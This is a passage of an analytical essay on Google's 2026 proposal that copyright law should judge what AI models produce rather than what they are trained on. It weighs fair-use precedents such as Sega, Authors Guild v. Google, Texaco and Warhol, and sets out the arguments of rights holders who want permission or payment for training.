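# Google's proposal that copyright should police what AI produces, not what it is trained on

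## What Google's paper says and the copyright law behind it

Developers, the companies that build chatbots and image generators, train them on enormous collections of text, pictures, sound and video, much of it copyrighted. They have often copied this material without asking the rights holders, meaning the authors, publishers, record labels and others who own the copyright. Whether they needed to ask remains unsettled in the United States. The California Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright* (2025), written by its staff, reports that authors, artists and publishers had more than 50 lawsuits under way on the question by December 2025.

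Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, a 21-page policy paper published on 25 June 2026, gives one page to copyright. PYMNTS's *Courts Split on Whether AI Training Is Fair Use* says Kent Walker, the company's president of global affairs, wrote it. Walker's announcement, *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (2026), separates "frontier" models, the most advanced ones, from the AI already in everyday use. For frontier models, Google wants a new standard-setting body funded by industry and overseen by a federal agency. For everyday AI, it wants governments to apply and adapt existing law, with attention to "outputs, not inputs". In copyright terms, an input is a work that a developer copies to train a model, and an output is what the model produces for a user.

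### The copyright page, claim by claim

Google's main claim is that using "publicly available web data" to train a model is "a transformative, non-expressive use". It likens training to an art student finding inspiration on a walk through a gallery. In copyright law, a use is transformative when it has a new purpose or character. For example, a novel entertains its readers, but a developer uses it to teach a model how language works. A use is non-expressive when a machine copies a work to extract facts or patterns without showing anyone the author's actual sentences or brushstrokes. The gallery comparison helps explain the idea of learning, but it leaves out the copies that a developer, unlike the student, has to make before training can start.

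Google says this use "should remain protected under fair use in the U.S." and under text-and-data-mining exceptions abroad. Fair use is a defence that excuses some unlicensed copying, and a mining exception is a statutory rule that permits copying for automated analysis. Google's word "remain" implies that the protection already exists, and the executive summary presents this as fact, but it is Google's reading of unsettled law. Complete Music Update's *Google says AI training is definitely fair use* (2026) objected to the assumption on behalf of the music business, which holds the opposite view, and noted that the White House wants the courts to decide.

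"Responsible model developers", Google writes, should let website owners choose whether their content is used in model development, through simple tags in robots.txt, a file that tells automated crawlers what they may collect. Google's own tag is Google-Extended. Erickson writes in *Google's ongoing commitment to supporting the information ecosystem* that it covers training future Gemini models and some uses of content in answers. The sentence recommending these controls begins "While this use is legally protected", so Google is describing good practice, not a right that an American author could enforce. Google also offers the choice to website owners, who may not own the copyright in everything they host.

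Google describes two financial arrangements. It is running pilots with websites whose content helps with grounding, which means fetching current documents when a user asks a question and basing the answer on them. It also has deals to pay for "access to and delivery of" specialised, non-public content. Neither arrangement pays for permission to train on the open web, which is consistent with the view that none is needed. Google describes these arrangements as the most "sustainable" kind of collaboration, but Search Engine Journal noted in *Google Claims AI Training Is Fair Use In New Governance Paper* that Google gave no programmes, terms or timelines.

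Google thinks copyright should focus on whether a particular output, such as a picture or passage, "actually copies an existing work", however someone made it. Technical safeguards can help stop a model from reproducing its training material. But Google doesn't want filters to decide automatically whether something is "too similar" to an earlier work, because it fears they would restrict new expression. In those cases, it prefers that rights holders report the material and services take it down.

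Google's *A practical approach to creative content and AI training*, an earlier post that the June paper links to, has a slightly different emphasis. It said that output filters could help restrict "substantially similar" outputs, and that models were getting better at distinguishing degrees of similarity. The two positions are compatible, since a filter can catch obvious cases and leave the hard ones to people, but the earlier post suggests a larger role for filtering.

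### What Google leaves out

The copyright page contains nothing about pirated books or paywalled articles. Google also does not say who is responsible for an infringing output, or what should happen to a developer that ignores an opt-out, which is an owner's signal that their content may not be used for AI.

Google's paper doesn't address piracy, which is awkward because it uses the phrase "publicly available". The U.S. Copyright Office, the federal agency that advises Congress on copyright, examined that phrase in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, released in pre-publication form in May 2025. The Office warned that the phrase isn't a synonym for "authorized" and may mean only that something is on the internet. Its example was the Pile, a well-known training dataset that contained both Wikipedia, whose text is often available under an open licence, and Books3, a set of 196,640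 books from an unauthorised file-sharing source. Google's paper doesn't define "publicly available" in a way that settles whether Books3 counts.

Google has answered some of these questions elsewhere. Its earlier post called for developers to acquire content "responsibly and lawfully" and to take reasonable steps to avoid training in ways that get round paywalls. Google's *Contribution to the Commission's Call for Evidence on a Targeted Initiative* (2026), stamped by the European Commission on 3 July, repeated the point about paywalls. It added that Google filters billions of web addresses out of its crawled training data because they have drawn valid copyright notices. Google also wants governments to let developers choose their protective measures, including filters.

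In its European submission, Google also argues that if a person's use of a chatbot leads to infringement, responsibility lies with that person and not with "the general-purpose tool they used", just as courts pursue the person who photocopies a book and not the maker of the photocopier. This seems right for a user who pastes in a chapter and asks for a lightly disguised version. It works less well when someone asks an innocent question and the model reproduces the chapter, because a photocopier copies only what its user puts in it.

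On ignored opt-outs, Google asked the Commission for policies that would make crawlers easier to identify and manage. Brooker (2026), in *Google accepts need for 'new value exchange' with publishers*, reported an industry executive's claim that AI companies had disregarded robots.txt signals and that his site had faced more than 12 million scrapes in three months. The June paper offers him no remedy. A US developer that ignores the signal has behaved badly, but under Google's reading of the law it has not infringed copyright by training, because training on public pages is fair use whatever the owner wants.

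### Is "only outputs should infringe" a fair summary?

Google wants copyright law to focus on what AI produces more than on what it is trained on. The company writes in its paper that the focus should "again be on outputs", and PYMNTS read the whole paper as a case for judging what a model produces over how someone built it. In a speech that August, Google went further and said that "traditional copyright has always focused on outputs, not inputs".

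The summary overstates the June paper's legal position. Google claims protection for training on publicly available web data, which is a large category but does not include every copy of every work. It bases that claim on fair use, which is a defence to copying. A company that believed copying an input could never infringe would not need that defence. Google asks that the law keep treating training copies as lawful, which it believes the law already does. It does not ask Congress to abolish rights holders' claims over those copies.

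The slogan can also make Google sound tougher on outputs than it is. When an output copies a work, the remedy in Google's paper is removal, and the paper does not mention damages.

### The right to make copies

American copyright law does apply to what AI is trained on, at least to begin with. Under 17 U.S.C. § 106, a copyright owner has the exclusive right "to reproduce the copyrighted work in copies". This reproduction right is separate from the right to distribute copies to the public, so a person can infringe by making a copy that nobody else ever sees.

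The U.S. Code (2011) defines a copy broadly, as any material object that holds a work in fixed form and from which people can perceive it, "either directly or with the aid of a machine or device". A file on a server qualifies even though people need a computer to read it.

A work can infringe copyright without being an exact copy. US courts ask whether it is substantially similar to the earlier work, meaning that it takes enough of that work's protected expression to infringe. Facts and ideas aren't protected, so anyone can use them. A novelist can write another thriller about a group of friends and an old death, but she can't reword somebody else's thriller scene by scene. Many cases fall between those two, and Google means these cases when it says that filters shouldn't decide what is "too similar".

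### One novel, from download to chatbot

Andrea Bartz, who wrote the novel *The Lost Night*, and two other authors sued Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), Anthropic held three pirated copies of the novel, from Books3 and two online pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. The company later bought print books in bulk, including *The Lost Night*, and its contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Anthropic therefore had at least four digital copies of the novel, not counting any made during training.

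The U.S. Copyright Office says collection of this kind "clearly" involves the reproduction right, and most of those who sent it comments either agreed or didn't dispute the point. A developer that collects only openly accessible web pages also makes copies at this stage. The right is still involved if the developer later deletes them, since the copying has already happened. Anthropic put its books in a central library that it meant to keep "forever", whether or not it ever trained a model on them.

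Preparing a book for training produced more copies. Engineers made a working copy from the library, then a cleaned copy without page numbers and repeated headers, then a "tokenized" copy, in which numbers stand for words and fragments of words. Software copied the tokenized version again and again during training. Anthropic admitted that even estimating the total would be impractical. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that at least one book by each author had been present at every step, though it didn't trace every title through the whole process.

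During training, the model receives a run of tokens, which are words or word fragments, and assigns a probability to each possible next one. Software compares this prediction with the actual next token, then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make that token more likely next time. For example, training on the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities* makes the model slightly more likely to predict "foolishness" after "it was the age of wisdom, it was the age of". Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts and something of how stories go.

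While this is happening, batches of text sit briefly in the computers' memory. Whether they count as copies depends on how long they last, because a copy must exist for "more than transitory duration". One US appeals court counted software that had stayed in memory long enough for a technician to inspect it. Another did not count fragments of a television programme held in memory for no more than 1.2 seconds. The U.S. Copyright Office suspected that the question may matter little for AI, because developers make longer-lasting copies anyway.

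The finished model is harder to classify. Its weights are a list of numbers, and nobody could open the file and read *The Lost Night* in it. Yet models sometimes memorize training material closely enough to reproduce it. If a model can produce a passage that the user didn't supply, the Office reasoned, the passage must exist in some form in the weights, much as a JPEG file holds a photograph as a set of numbers. Someone who copies those weights may therefore be copying the passage. How much models memorize is in dispute. The judge in Bartz's case assumed, as the authors contended, that the models held "compressed" copies of their books.

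Next a user types a prompt. If the system uses grounding, it may copy documents at this point or draw on a database of copies the developer made earlier. A question about *The Lost Night* could pull in a newspaper's review of the novel, and the review has its own copyright.

Google's preferred question applies only at the last stage, when the model produces an output. A reply that reproduced pages of the novel would probably infringe, but a new thriller that borrowed none of Bartz's expression would not, even if it competed with hers for readers. In the actual case, the authors sued only over copies that Claude's users would never see. They didn't claim that Claude had given any user an infringing copy, partly because Anthropic had put filters between the model and the public.

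### Fair use and mining exceptions

None of this makes the earlier copies unlawful by itself. The reproduction right is subject to exceptions, and the one that matters most to US developers is fair use. The U.S. Code's *17 U.S.C. §107. Limitations on exclusive rights* gives criticism, news reporting, teaching and research as examples of purposes that may qualify, then directs courts to consider four factors:

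1. The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial. Google's word "transformative" belongs here.
2. The nature of the copyrighted work. A novel usually has a stronger claim to protection than a table of facts.
3. How much of the work the copier used, and how important that portion was. Training tends to use all of a book, though a court may accept this if the purpose requires it.
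4. The effect on the potential market for the work, or on its value. The parties to AI cases fight over lost sales, lost licence fees and competition from machine-made books.

As the California Legislature's staff explain, courts have to weigh the four fair use factors together in light of copyright's purpose. There is no formula for combining them. The party that relies on fair use has to prove it, so in a training case the burden falls on the developer.

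Courts can also rule differently on different copies of the same book. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), a short summary of the ruling, records that the judge excused the copies Anthropic used for training and the scans of books it had bought, but not the pirated copies in its library. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that copyright has always been about outputs, because Anthropic lost on the pirated copies although no one alleged an infringing output.

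Many other countries have no general fair use defence, so their developers look to mining exceptions instead. A developer that meets an exception's conditions may copy without a judge having to balance four factors first. Article 4 of the European Union's copyright directive permits mining unless rights holders opt out, as Google acknowledged in its European submission. The opt-out that Google presents as a courtesy in the United States therefore has legal force in Europe. Some countries, including the UK, have no mining exception for commercial developers. In March 2026 the UK government dropped its latest plan to create one, Complete Music Update reported.

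### Notice and takedown

Google recommends handling infringing outputs with a procedure from the 1990s web, in which a rights holder finds and reports infringing material and the service removes it. In the United States, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 gives services a strong reason to cooperate, because a host that meets the law's conditions and acts promptly on valid notices can avoid paying damages for what its users upload. Google already processes millions of requests a week to remove search results.

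Notice-and-takedown suits a pirated film posted at a web address, where the studio's lawyers can find and report it. A chatbot's reply usually appears on one person's screen, so unless that person publishes it, an author whose pages it reproduces has no posted copy to report.

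## The case for judging only what AI produces

The better defence of Google's focus on outputs is that training takes nothing copyright protects. If that is right, an author has no complaint until a model produces something that copies her work. Google can't rely on the argument that outputs are easier to police, because a chatbot's private replies are often harder for an author to see than a training dataset.

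### Copying that nobody reads

Google set out this argument most fully in February 2025, in its response to a UK government consultation on copyright and AI. It has four steps:

1. Copyright protects an author's expression. Facts, ideas and general styles are free for anyone to take.
2. Training extracts patterns. A model picks up the order and frequency of tokens, and the relationships it learns lie "ultimately not in any individual text" but in the whole collection.
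3. Nobody reads the copies. Developers copy "in a technical sense, but not in a normative sense", because they don't pass on the work's expression "to be read or otherwise enjoyed".
4. The owner therefore loses nothing protected until an output repeats the work, and ordinary infringement law covers that.

A technical copy is any file that contains the author's words. A copy in the "normative sense," as Google uses the term, is one that matters to the law because someone might read it instead of buying the book. The engineers who turned Andrea Bartz's novel into numbers and ran it through a training program weren't doing so to read the story. The number of copies they made this way had no effect on how many readers she had.

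I think the step about patterns is the most vulnerable.

Nobody owns grammar, but a model learns it by predicting each successive token in an author's actual sentences. Unlike a search index, which can record a novel's words in any order, a language model must be trained on them in the order the author chose, and that order is part of what copyright protects. Supporters of Google's proposal reply that learning from expression is different from taking it, since a young novelist also learns from how other people arrange their words. The dispute is therefore about whether an author can control the use of her sentences in training when nobody receives the sentences themselves.

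Google also told the UK government that there are "no copies of content in the model itself", which is hard to reconcile with the passages that models memorize.

In the same response, Google conceded that UK law doesn't clearly settle the status of non-expressive uses, and it asked for a new exception. In the United States, however, it presents much the same argument as a description of existing law, so Google needs precedents to support it.

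### Sega and the dismantled game cartridges

One of the best precedents for developers concerns the Sega Genesis, a games console. Accolade, an independent games company, wanted to sell games for it and considered taking a licence, but gave up because Sega would have insisted on manufacturing all of Accolade's games. Instead, Accolade bought a console and three Sega cartridges, wired in a device that translated the cartridges' code into human-readable form, and printed the results. Its engineers compared the printouts to work out what a game needed to run on the console. They wrote this up in a manual that, by their account, contained none of Sega's code, and Accolade used the manual to adapt its own games.

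When Sega sued, Accolade argued that copying at an intermediate stage couldn't infringe unless the finished product was substantially similar to the original, which is close to saying that only outputs count. Reinhardt (1992) rejected that argument in *Sega Enterprises Ltd. v. Accolade Inc*, writing for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He wrote that intermediate copying may infringe "regardless of whether the end product of the copying also infringes those rights".

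Accolade won anyway, because the court found fair use. The company had copied whole programs for a commercial purpose, but it did so to get at functional details that copyright didn't protect, and it had no other way to reach them. The court also distinguished between replacing a work and entering the market for works of the same type. A sports fan might easily buy both Sega's football game and Accolade's. Sega could still sue over Accolade's finished games if they copied its own.

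Google wants nearly the same arrangement for AI, with wholesale copying excused at the start and the finished product open to challenge. But Reinhardt gave Sega's programs less protection than "more traditional literary works" because nobody could examine their functional parts without copying them, whereas anyone can open a novel and see the plot. Developers can answer that no reader could see how words fit together across billions of pages, so a machine has to copy the pages to find out.

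Google also told the UK government that no particular work is necessary for training, which is hard to reconcile with that answer. Accolade had to copy Sega's cartridges to learn about Sega's console, but a developer that could replace Bartz's novel with another, perhaps by an author who had agreed, has a weaker claim to need hers. Google says it needs the collection as a whole. This is a good reason to want a great deal of text, but it doesn't quite explain why the collection must include work by people who object.

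### Google's scanned books

In 2004 Google began scanning books from major research libraries without asking the authors. By 2015 it had scanned more than 20 million. Users could search for a word and learn which books contained it and how often. They could also see up to three "snippets" per search, each usually an eighth of a page. Google permanently withheld one page in ten, and it turned snippets off for dictionaries, cookbooks and books of short poems, where a few lines might be all a reader wanted.

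The precedent that developers value most is probably *Authors Guild v. Google, Inc* (2015), in which the Second Circuit ruled for Google. The judges said the dispute "tests the boundaries of fair use", but they had "no difficulty" in finding that copying whole books to build a search tool was highly transformative. The tool gave people information about books without giving them a substantial substitute. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary, the court accepted that there might be "some loss of sales" but thought the snippets it showed were too "cumbersome, disjointed, and incomplete" to replace a purchase.

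The project's "ngrams" tool resembles training quite closely. It counts how often words and phrases appear in books over the centuries, so a historian can see when writers switched from "the United States are" to "the United States is". The tool draws statistics from copyrighted books without showing anyone their pages. On Google's account of training, a language model does the same on a far larger scale.

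However, the Second Circuit said that a copier must justify the taking, and Google's justification was that it provided "otherwise unavailable information about the originals". A chatbot that writes a new thriller differs in an important way, because it gives readers no information about Bartz's. The court said that copying for a purpose unrelated to the original might still be fair, but the copier would have to justify it. The case therefore helps developers a good deal but doesn't settle the question in their favor.

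The judges also considered whether hackers might steal and release the stored scans, and found no unreasonable risk on the evidence before them. They would have had no reason to consider this if copyright applied only to the snippets that users saw.

### Has copyright "always" been about outputs?

Kent Walker went further than these cases allow in his speech at the Global Forum on Intellectual Property in Singapore on 26 August 2026. According to Google's transcript, he said that copyright "has always focused on outputs, not inputs" and that a rule requiring a commercial licence for every piece of publicly available training data "would end AI innovation". He proposed a broad right to train, with a machine-readable opt-out, as "the reasonable middle way".

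He extended the claim to grounding, which he called transformative. The June paper had made that claim only for training. Grounding is harder to defend as non-expressive because the system fetches a particular article to answer a particular question, and some of what the journalist wrote may reach the user.

"Always" is historically wrong, because the reproduction right covers copies that nobody publishes, and the court in *Sega* refused to exempt intermediate copies. *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994) is an even clearer counterexample, since an oil company lost that case over photocopies kept in a filing cabinet.

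Texaco employed 400 to 500 research scientists and circulated journals among them. To keep the trial manageable, the two sides picked one scientist at random, a chemical engineer named Donald Chickering, and the publishers chose eight articles from his files. He or his colleagues had photocopied all eight in full from the *Journal of Catalysis*, but Chickering never used five of them. Texaco had paid for its subscriptions and pointed out that it didn't sell or distribute the photocopies in competition with the journal.

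Texaco still lost, even though no infringing product ever left the company. Chief Judge Newman, writing for the Second Circuit, found that Chickering had made the copies for "the same basic purpose" as anyone who obtains the original, which was to have the article on the shelf in case he needed it. Texaco was encouraging its scientists to multiply copies "while avoiding payment". The U.S. Copyright Office's case summary, *Am. Geophysical Union v. Texaco, Inc*, also notes the harm to the publishers' subscription and licensing revenue.

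Google's best reply is that Texaco copied the articles for people to read, whereas nobody keeps a training copy for that reason. Chickering was the kind of reader the journal was meant for, and a photocopy gave him what a subscription would have. The history of the two cases supports this reply, because Pierre Leval, the trial judge who first ruled against Texaco, later wrote the appeals court's opinion in favour of Google's book scanning and evidently saw no contradiction between the two rulings.

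But accepting this reply means giving up Walker's slogan, because it replaces a rule about outputs with a rule about purpose. To apply that rule, a court has to ask why a developer made and kept its copies, and some of them may fail the test. For example, the books in Anthropic's permanent library seem more like the copies Chickering kept on his shelf than the copies made in training do.

Walker also named player pianos, an odd choice for his side, among the technologies to which copyright law had "flexed" without a revolution. In 1908 the Supreme Court held that a piano roll was not a copy of a song, largely because people couldn't read it as music. Congress responded the next year by giving composers a right to payment when manufacturers made rolls of their songs.

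### The student in the library

Walker compared AI training to students reading novels in a public library, learning how plot twists work and going home to write their own. The students haven't infringed anyone's copyright, and he said AI training works in "an analytically identical way". His analogy is better than the art student analogy in Google's June paper because it is more precise about what the student learns.

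The analogy is right about the result of learning. Nobody owns the plot twist, so a student who learns it from borrowed books may write a thriller that outsells them all, and the writers she learned from can't sue over the lost sales. If a model's output also contains none of their expression, it is fair to ask why the same competition should be unlawful when it comes from a machine.

The comparison to a student is weaker on how the learning happens. As with the gallery comparison, a developer has to copy the works to train a model, while a student can learn from them without making a copy. A court might well let a student photocopy a few chapters for her own research, but Judge Newman's opinion in the Texaco case expressly distinguished that kind of individual copying from the company's systematic, institutional copying.

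Scale widens the difference between a model's training and a person's reading. Sag (2025) notes in *Copyright and the AI Action Plan* that Meta's Llama 3 model trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. If a token is about three-quarters of a word, someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need roughly 250,000 years to read them all. A trained model can also write for millions of people at once, while a student who learns from library books becomes one more novelist. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, the law professor Lee (2025) quotes a federal judge who drew the same distinction in a case against Meta. The judge observed that a model's consumption of a book "is different than a person's", and that Meta had used the books to build a tool that could generate many kinds of text.

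Walker's students also have lawful access to the library's books, because somebody bought or donated them. The comparison works well when a web crawler finds an essay that its author posted for everyone to read, but a crawler may also find a pirated novel. Lee, who broadly supports the developers, argues that piracy shouldn't automatically defeat fair use, because Congress required a lawfully made copy in some other copyright exceptions but not in the fair use statute. That is a reasonable reading of the statute, but comparing a pirated collection to a public library is misleading.

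### "Fungible" books and a filter on inputs

In its July 2026 submission to the European Commission, Google writes less about students and more about markets. It supports the EU's existing exception for text and data mining, with its opt-out. Google argues that this keeps costs down because owners who don't object can do nothing, while those who do can reserve their rights and try to negotiate.

Rightsholders who opt out may still struggle to get paid. Google told the Commission that an opt-out doesn't entitle anyone to a licence or a fee, partly because training content is often "fungible", or interchangeable. It said developers use the content to model "the characteristics of language", not for its expression. This supports the non-expressive argument, since a developer that would accept any competent novel presumably isn't seeking the expression in Bartz's. It also helps Google negotiate,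 because a seller can't charge much for a work that has thousands of substitutes.

The claim is more plausible for a single book, which may be replaceable, than for books in general. Lee's testimony cites internal emails in which Meta's developers called Library Genesis, the pirate collection, "essential" for matching the best models' results. The judge in that case found that books make especially valuable training data. Google told the Commission that it pays for specialised material and prioritises science, mathematics and learning.

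The submission also weakens the idea that copyright should leave inputs alone. Google asked policymakers to focus on outputs "rather than" training inputs, yet its own filter for web addresses with valid copyright notices controls inputs before training, for copyright reasons, whether or not a model would have reproduced the pages. Google even said it would welcome policies that help developers exclude "commercial scale infringing domains" from the data they crawl, although a pirate site would be as acceptable a source as a publisher's own if only outputs mattered.

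Google's voluntary use of a filter doesn't prove that the law requires one, and Google firmly opposes such a requirement. It says that checking everything online for infringement before training would be "impossible". The filter avoids that problem by relying on notices that owners have already sent to Google's services, so it doesn't help owners who have never sent one. In practice, Google seems to accept that developers should screen out some infringing sources, but it objects to having to ask permission for the rest.

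### How the slogan reached copyright

"Focus on outputs" began as advice about AI regulation in general. Google's earlier post *7 principles for getting AI regulation right* used the phrase to mean that governments should regulate what AI systems do rather than the computer science behind them. Copyright was a separate principle, under which Google defended fair use and supported opt-outs.

In its 2025 filings, Google focused on the freedom to train. It told the UK government that training on the open web "must be free", and that an owner's right to refuse "does not extend to a right to be paid". A month later it asked the White House to support copyright exceptions covering "copyrighted, publicly available material", as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. That wording was franker than the June 2026 paper's "publicly available web data", which omits that much of the data is under copyright.

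The two ideas had been combined by June 2025, when *AI, Copyright and the Public Good* (Williamson, 2025), a paper written for Google, concluded that copyright protection should focus on "model outputs rather than inputs". Google adopted this as a recommendation a year later, and two months after that Walker was presenting it as what copyright had always done. The slogan became bolder over this period, but the legal argument for it hardly changed.

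### Who else holds this view

OpenAI sent the White House a similar request on the same day as Google in March 2025. According to Cloudwards' *U.S. AI Action Plan Proposals*, OpenAI cited national security, economic growth and competition with China. These are reasons for a government to want AI companies to succeed, but they don't show that training is fair to authors. A government that accepted them could still make developers pay authors.

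The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, has a longer record on the subject and different motives. Writing about the book-scanning decision, EFF highlighted the court's point that reviewers, journalists and parodists also work for profit, so Google's commercial interest didn't rule out a fair-use defence. EFF's *Search Engines, AI, And The Long Fight Over Fair Use* (2026) defended training as a form of analysis, like indexing the web or mining scientific papers. If analysis required permission, medical and scientific researchers would need licences too. EFF takes workers' fears about automation seriously but thinks copyright is the wrong way to address them.

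EFF also warns that only the largest technology companies could afford licences covering millions of works. Google is one of those companies, so EFF is defending Google's legal position partly because the alternative might entrench Google. The argument deserves some weight because EFF has no model to sell, but it is a stronger objection to expensive licensing than to any payment at all.

Sag argues on practical grounds that the most advanced models train on too much data for licensing to work. He adds that strict American rules would achieve little, because companies could train in a more permissive country and then bring the finished model to the United States. If he is right, American authors would face the same competition even under a strict rule.

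Lee's support is the most carefully qualified. He agrees with two federal judges who found in June 2025 that training served a highly transformative purpose, and he regards a model's outputs as separate uses that can infringe on their own. This is close to Google's view, but he also told the Senate that the training itself may not be fair use if a model routinely reproduces the works it was trained on because its developer failed to install adequate safeguards.

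## The case for requiring permission or payment

Organisations that represent authors, musicians and publishers mostly reject the idea that copyright law should apply only once a model repeats someone's work. They want developers to ask permission before training, or at least to pay. The Copyright Alliance (2025), which says it represents more than 2 million individual creators and 15,000 organisations, told the White House that US copyright law is "unequivocally an 'opt-in' regime".

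The Copyright Alliance's legal argument starts with the reproduction right. Its position paper *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls this a "stand-alone" right, which a developer can violate regardless of what the model later produces. Google could agree, since it relies on fair use as a defence. The rights holders also dispute that defence, but their more basic complaint is about who keeps the value of the copies.

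### Permission before training

If a developer trains a model on Andrea Bartz's novel and filters its output so that it never repeats her sentences, an output-only rule gives her no claim, even though the developer thought her book worth copying and sells a product made partly from it. The Authors Guild (2025), an association of about 17,000 professional writers, calls this a subsidy. It points out that nobody expects AI companies to get free electricity, data centres or programmers. Full-time authors earned a median of just over $20,000 from writing in 2022.

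The electricity comparison isn't quite fair, since a power station burns more fuel for every customer and Bartz still has her novel after a developer copies it. But all copying leaves the author with the original, and copyright exists because books cost much more to write than to copy. It matters more whether developers want the part of a book that belongs to its author. The Guild says they do, and quotes the novelist David Baldacci, who told a Senate subcommittee that developers could have used dictionaries if they had only needed words, but that they needed "complete, well-crafted, living, breathing stories". This is a good answer to Google's claim that it uses books to model "the characteristics of language". The Guild weakens it, though, by including "different perspectives, opinions, and ideas" in what models learn, because copyright doesn't protect ideas.

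Rights holders also care about when they can object. The Guild argues that once a developer has trained a model on a book, the author has no say over the summaries, excerpts and imitations that users ask for. The Copyright Alliance adds that developers would struggle to remove whole works from a finished model. Jason Kint, who runs the publishers' trade body Digital Content Next, complained in Digiday's *Google’s AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can’t safely use* that a British ruling on AI search did nothing about the content developers had already taken for training.

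On this view, an author's best chance to set terms comes before training. Bartz might agree to license her novel only if the chatbot refuses to write thrillers in her style. The Copyright Alliance cites the chance to negotiate such safeguards as a reason for licensing, but concedes that merely imitating an artist's style isn't infringement. A permission rule would help Bartz obtain by contract something that copyright doesn't give her. Developers can reasonably call that an indirect extension of copyright, but authors can reply that licences often work this way, as when a novelist sells the film rights and insists on approving the script.

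The decision to grant permission would also belong to the rights holder, who may not be the author. The Authors Guild argues in *AI Licensing for Authors* that publishers should get an author's separate agreement before licensing a book for training, but it acknowledges that some academic contracts transfer the whole copyright to the publisher. For academics who signed such contracts, a permission rule could give their publisher a new source of income and leave them no say in the licensing.

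### Pages that anyone can read

News publishers have a harder case to make than novelists because they put many of their articles on the open web themselves. In June 2026 Digital Content Next sent a legal letter to Common Crawl, a non-profit that collects billions of web pages a month and gives them away. *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the letter demanded that Common Crawl stop collecting protected content from Digital Content Next's members and remove what it already held. The lawyers wrote that copyright law "is not an opt-out regime".

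The New York Times said in its lawsuit against OpenAI that Common Crawl made up 60% of the training mix for GPT-3, an early language model. Rich Skrenta, Common Crawl's director, has denied that its crawler goes behind paywalls. He has also said that publishers who didn't want their content on the internet shouldn't have put it there. That is a poor reply, because publishing an article for people to read doesn't give everyone permission to copy it into a dataset. But the lack of permission doesn't settle the matter in the publishers' favor, because fair use doesn't require permission.

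The News/Media Alliance makes more modest demands in *News Publishers Demand Accountability from Common Crawl Over Unauthorized Use of Content*. It wants Common Crawl to honour requests to remove material and to warn users that they may not use it commercially without express permission. This matters because a developer can obtain an article from Common Crawl without visiting the publisher's site.

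The two sides disagree less about the rest of the web than their slogans suggest. Google claims fair use for "publicly available web data". The Authors Guild says developers don't need to license everything online, and it exempts much of what people post without trying to earn money from it, such as social media posts, corporate web pages and user comments. It also says that commercially released books are rarely available free and legally on the open internet. If both sides kept to these positions, they would mainly be arguing about professional work that anyone can open in a browser, including journalism, photographs and music videos.

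Few rights holders have answered Google's June paper directly. Complete Music Update reported that the music industry wants new protections on outputs, including against digital replicas of performers, but still insists on permission for inputs. It said Google's offer was "almost certainly" not the compromise that British ministers had hoped for. It also described a lawsuit by independent musicians against Google over training. Google argues that the case should be dismissed because the musicians gave permission when they uploaded their videos to YouTube, though they may not have thought they were agreeing to training. A company can argue both permission and fair use in the same case.

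Gondwe (2026) made a wider objection, summed up in his title, *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*. Google draws the copyright boundary at the output, so under its plan an author whose work a developer copied for training hasn't suffered a harm that needs a remedy.

Roxanne Carter, Google's head of public policy for copyright, told British lawmakers that the company would pay for access but not for training on open pages. One publishing executive objected to separating training from outputs at all, and Digiday's *Google has drawn its AI payment lines* reported that publishers saw this as a "false distinction". Danielle Coffey, head of the News/Media Alliance, said Google's willingness to pay was "mostly immaterial" because the question was what the law required.

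### Is a missing licence fee a harm?

In October 2026 the Copyright Alliance (2026) filed a brief supporting the authors and news organisations that are suing OpenAI in New York. It argued that "robust licensing markets" for training already exist, so a developer that takes a work without paying harms the owner's market, which counts against fair use.

The argument from lost fees can be circular. A developer owes Bartz a fee only if the law requires permission, so the missing fee can't by itself prove that the law does. By the same logic, a newspaper that quoted her novel in a review would harm the market for licences to quote novels in reviews. The judges in the Texaco photocopying case saw this problem and counted lost fees only from markets that were "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". Texaco could already have bought photocopying licences through a clearing house.

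This is why rights holders keep lists of AI deals. The Authors Guild lists deals with book publishers, including Wiley, Taylor & Francis, HarperCollins and several university presses, and with news organisations, including the Associated Press and the Financial Times. These deals make it harder to argue that the market for training licences is imaginary. But some may pay for access to private archives or for the right to show articles to users, and a court would learn less from those about what permission to train is worth.

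The Guild also compares developers to the first film studios, which couldn't have avoided paying novelists by pointing out that no market for film rights existed before film. The comparison is less helpful than it looks, because an output-only rule would have covered a film adaptation, which shows its audience the novel's characters and scenes.

Rights holders have a better precedent in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*, a 2023 Supreme Court decision. Andy Warhol made a series of silkscreens from Lynn Goldsmith's photograph of the musician Prince. After Prince died, a magazine publisher paid Warhol's foundation $10,000 to use one of them and paid Goldsmith nothing. The foundation argued that Warhol had given the photograph a new meaning. The Court held that this wasn't enough on the first fair use factor, because both pictures served the same commercial purpose, as magazine portraits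 of Prince. The Copyright Alliance says this decision significantly undermines the earlier cases that developers rely on.

Whether *Warhol* helps copyright owners against AI developers depends on which use a court examines. If the court looks only at training, the developer is converting a song into numbers to adjust a model, which is clearly a different purpose from listening to it. But a court that considers the whole business would see the developer copying songs to sell a product that generates songs. The Copyright Alliance (2023) was already objecting to separating the output from training when judging whether a use is transformative.

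Those who favor requiring permission or payment can consistently argue that copying an input can infringe regardless of what the model produces, and that outputs matter to fair use. Infringement depends on whether someone made a copy, and fair use depends partly on why they made it. A court can reasonably consider the outputs only when it turns to fair use. Google also has to rely on purpose, and it would be odd to judge a developer's purpose without looking at the product it was building.

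### Payment without a veto

Some governments and scholars would replace the owner's right to refuse with a right to reliable payment. Under a compulsory licence, anyone may use a work on terms set by law, and the owner can't refuse. Congress created such a licence for piano rolls in 1909. Once a composer had allowed one company to make a mechanical copy of a song, other companies could make their own by paying two cents a copy.

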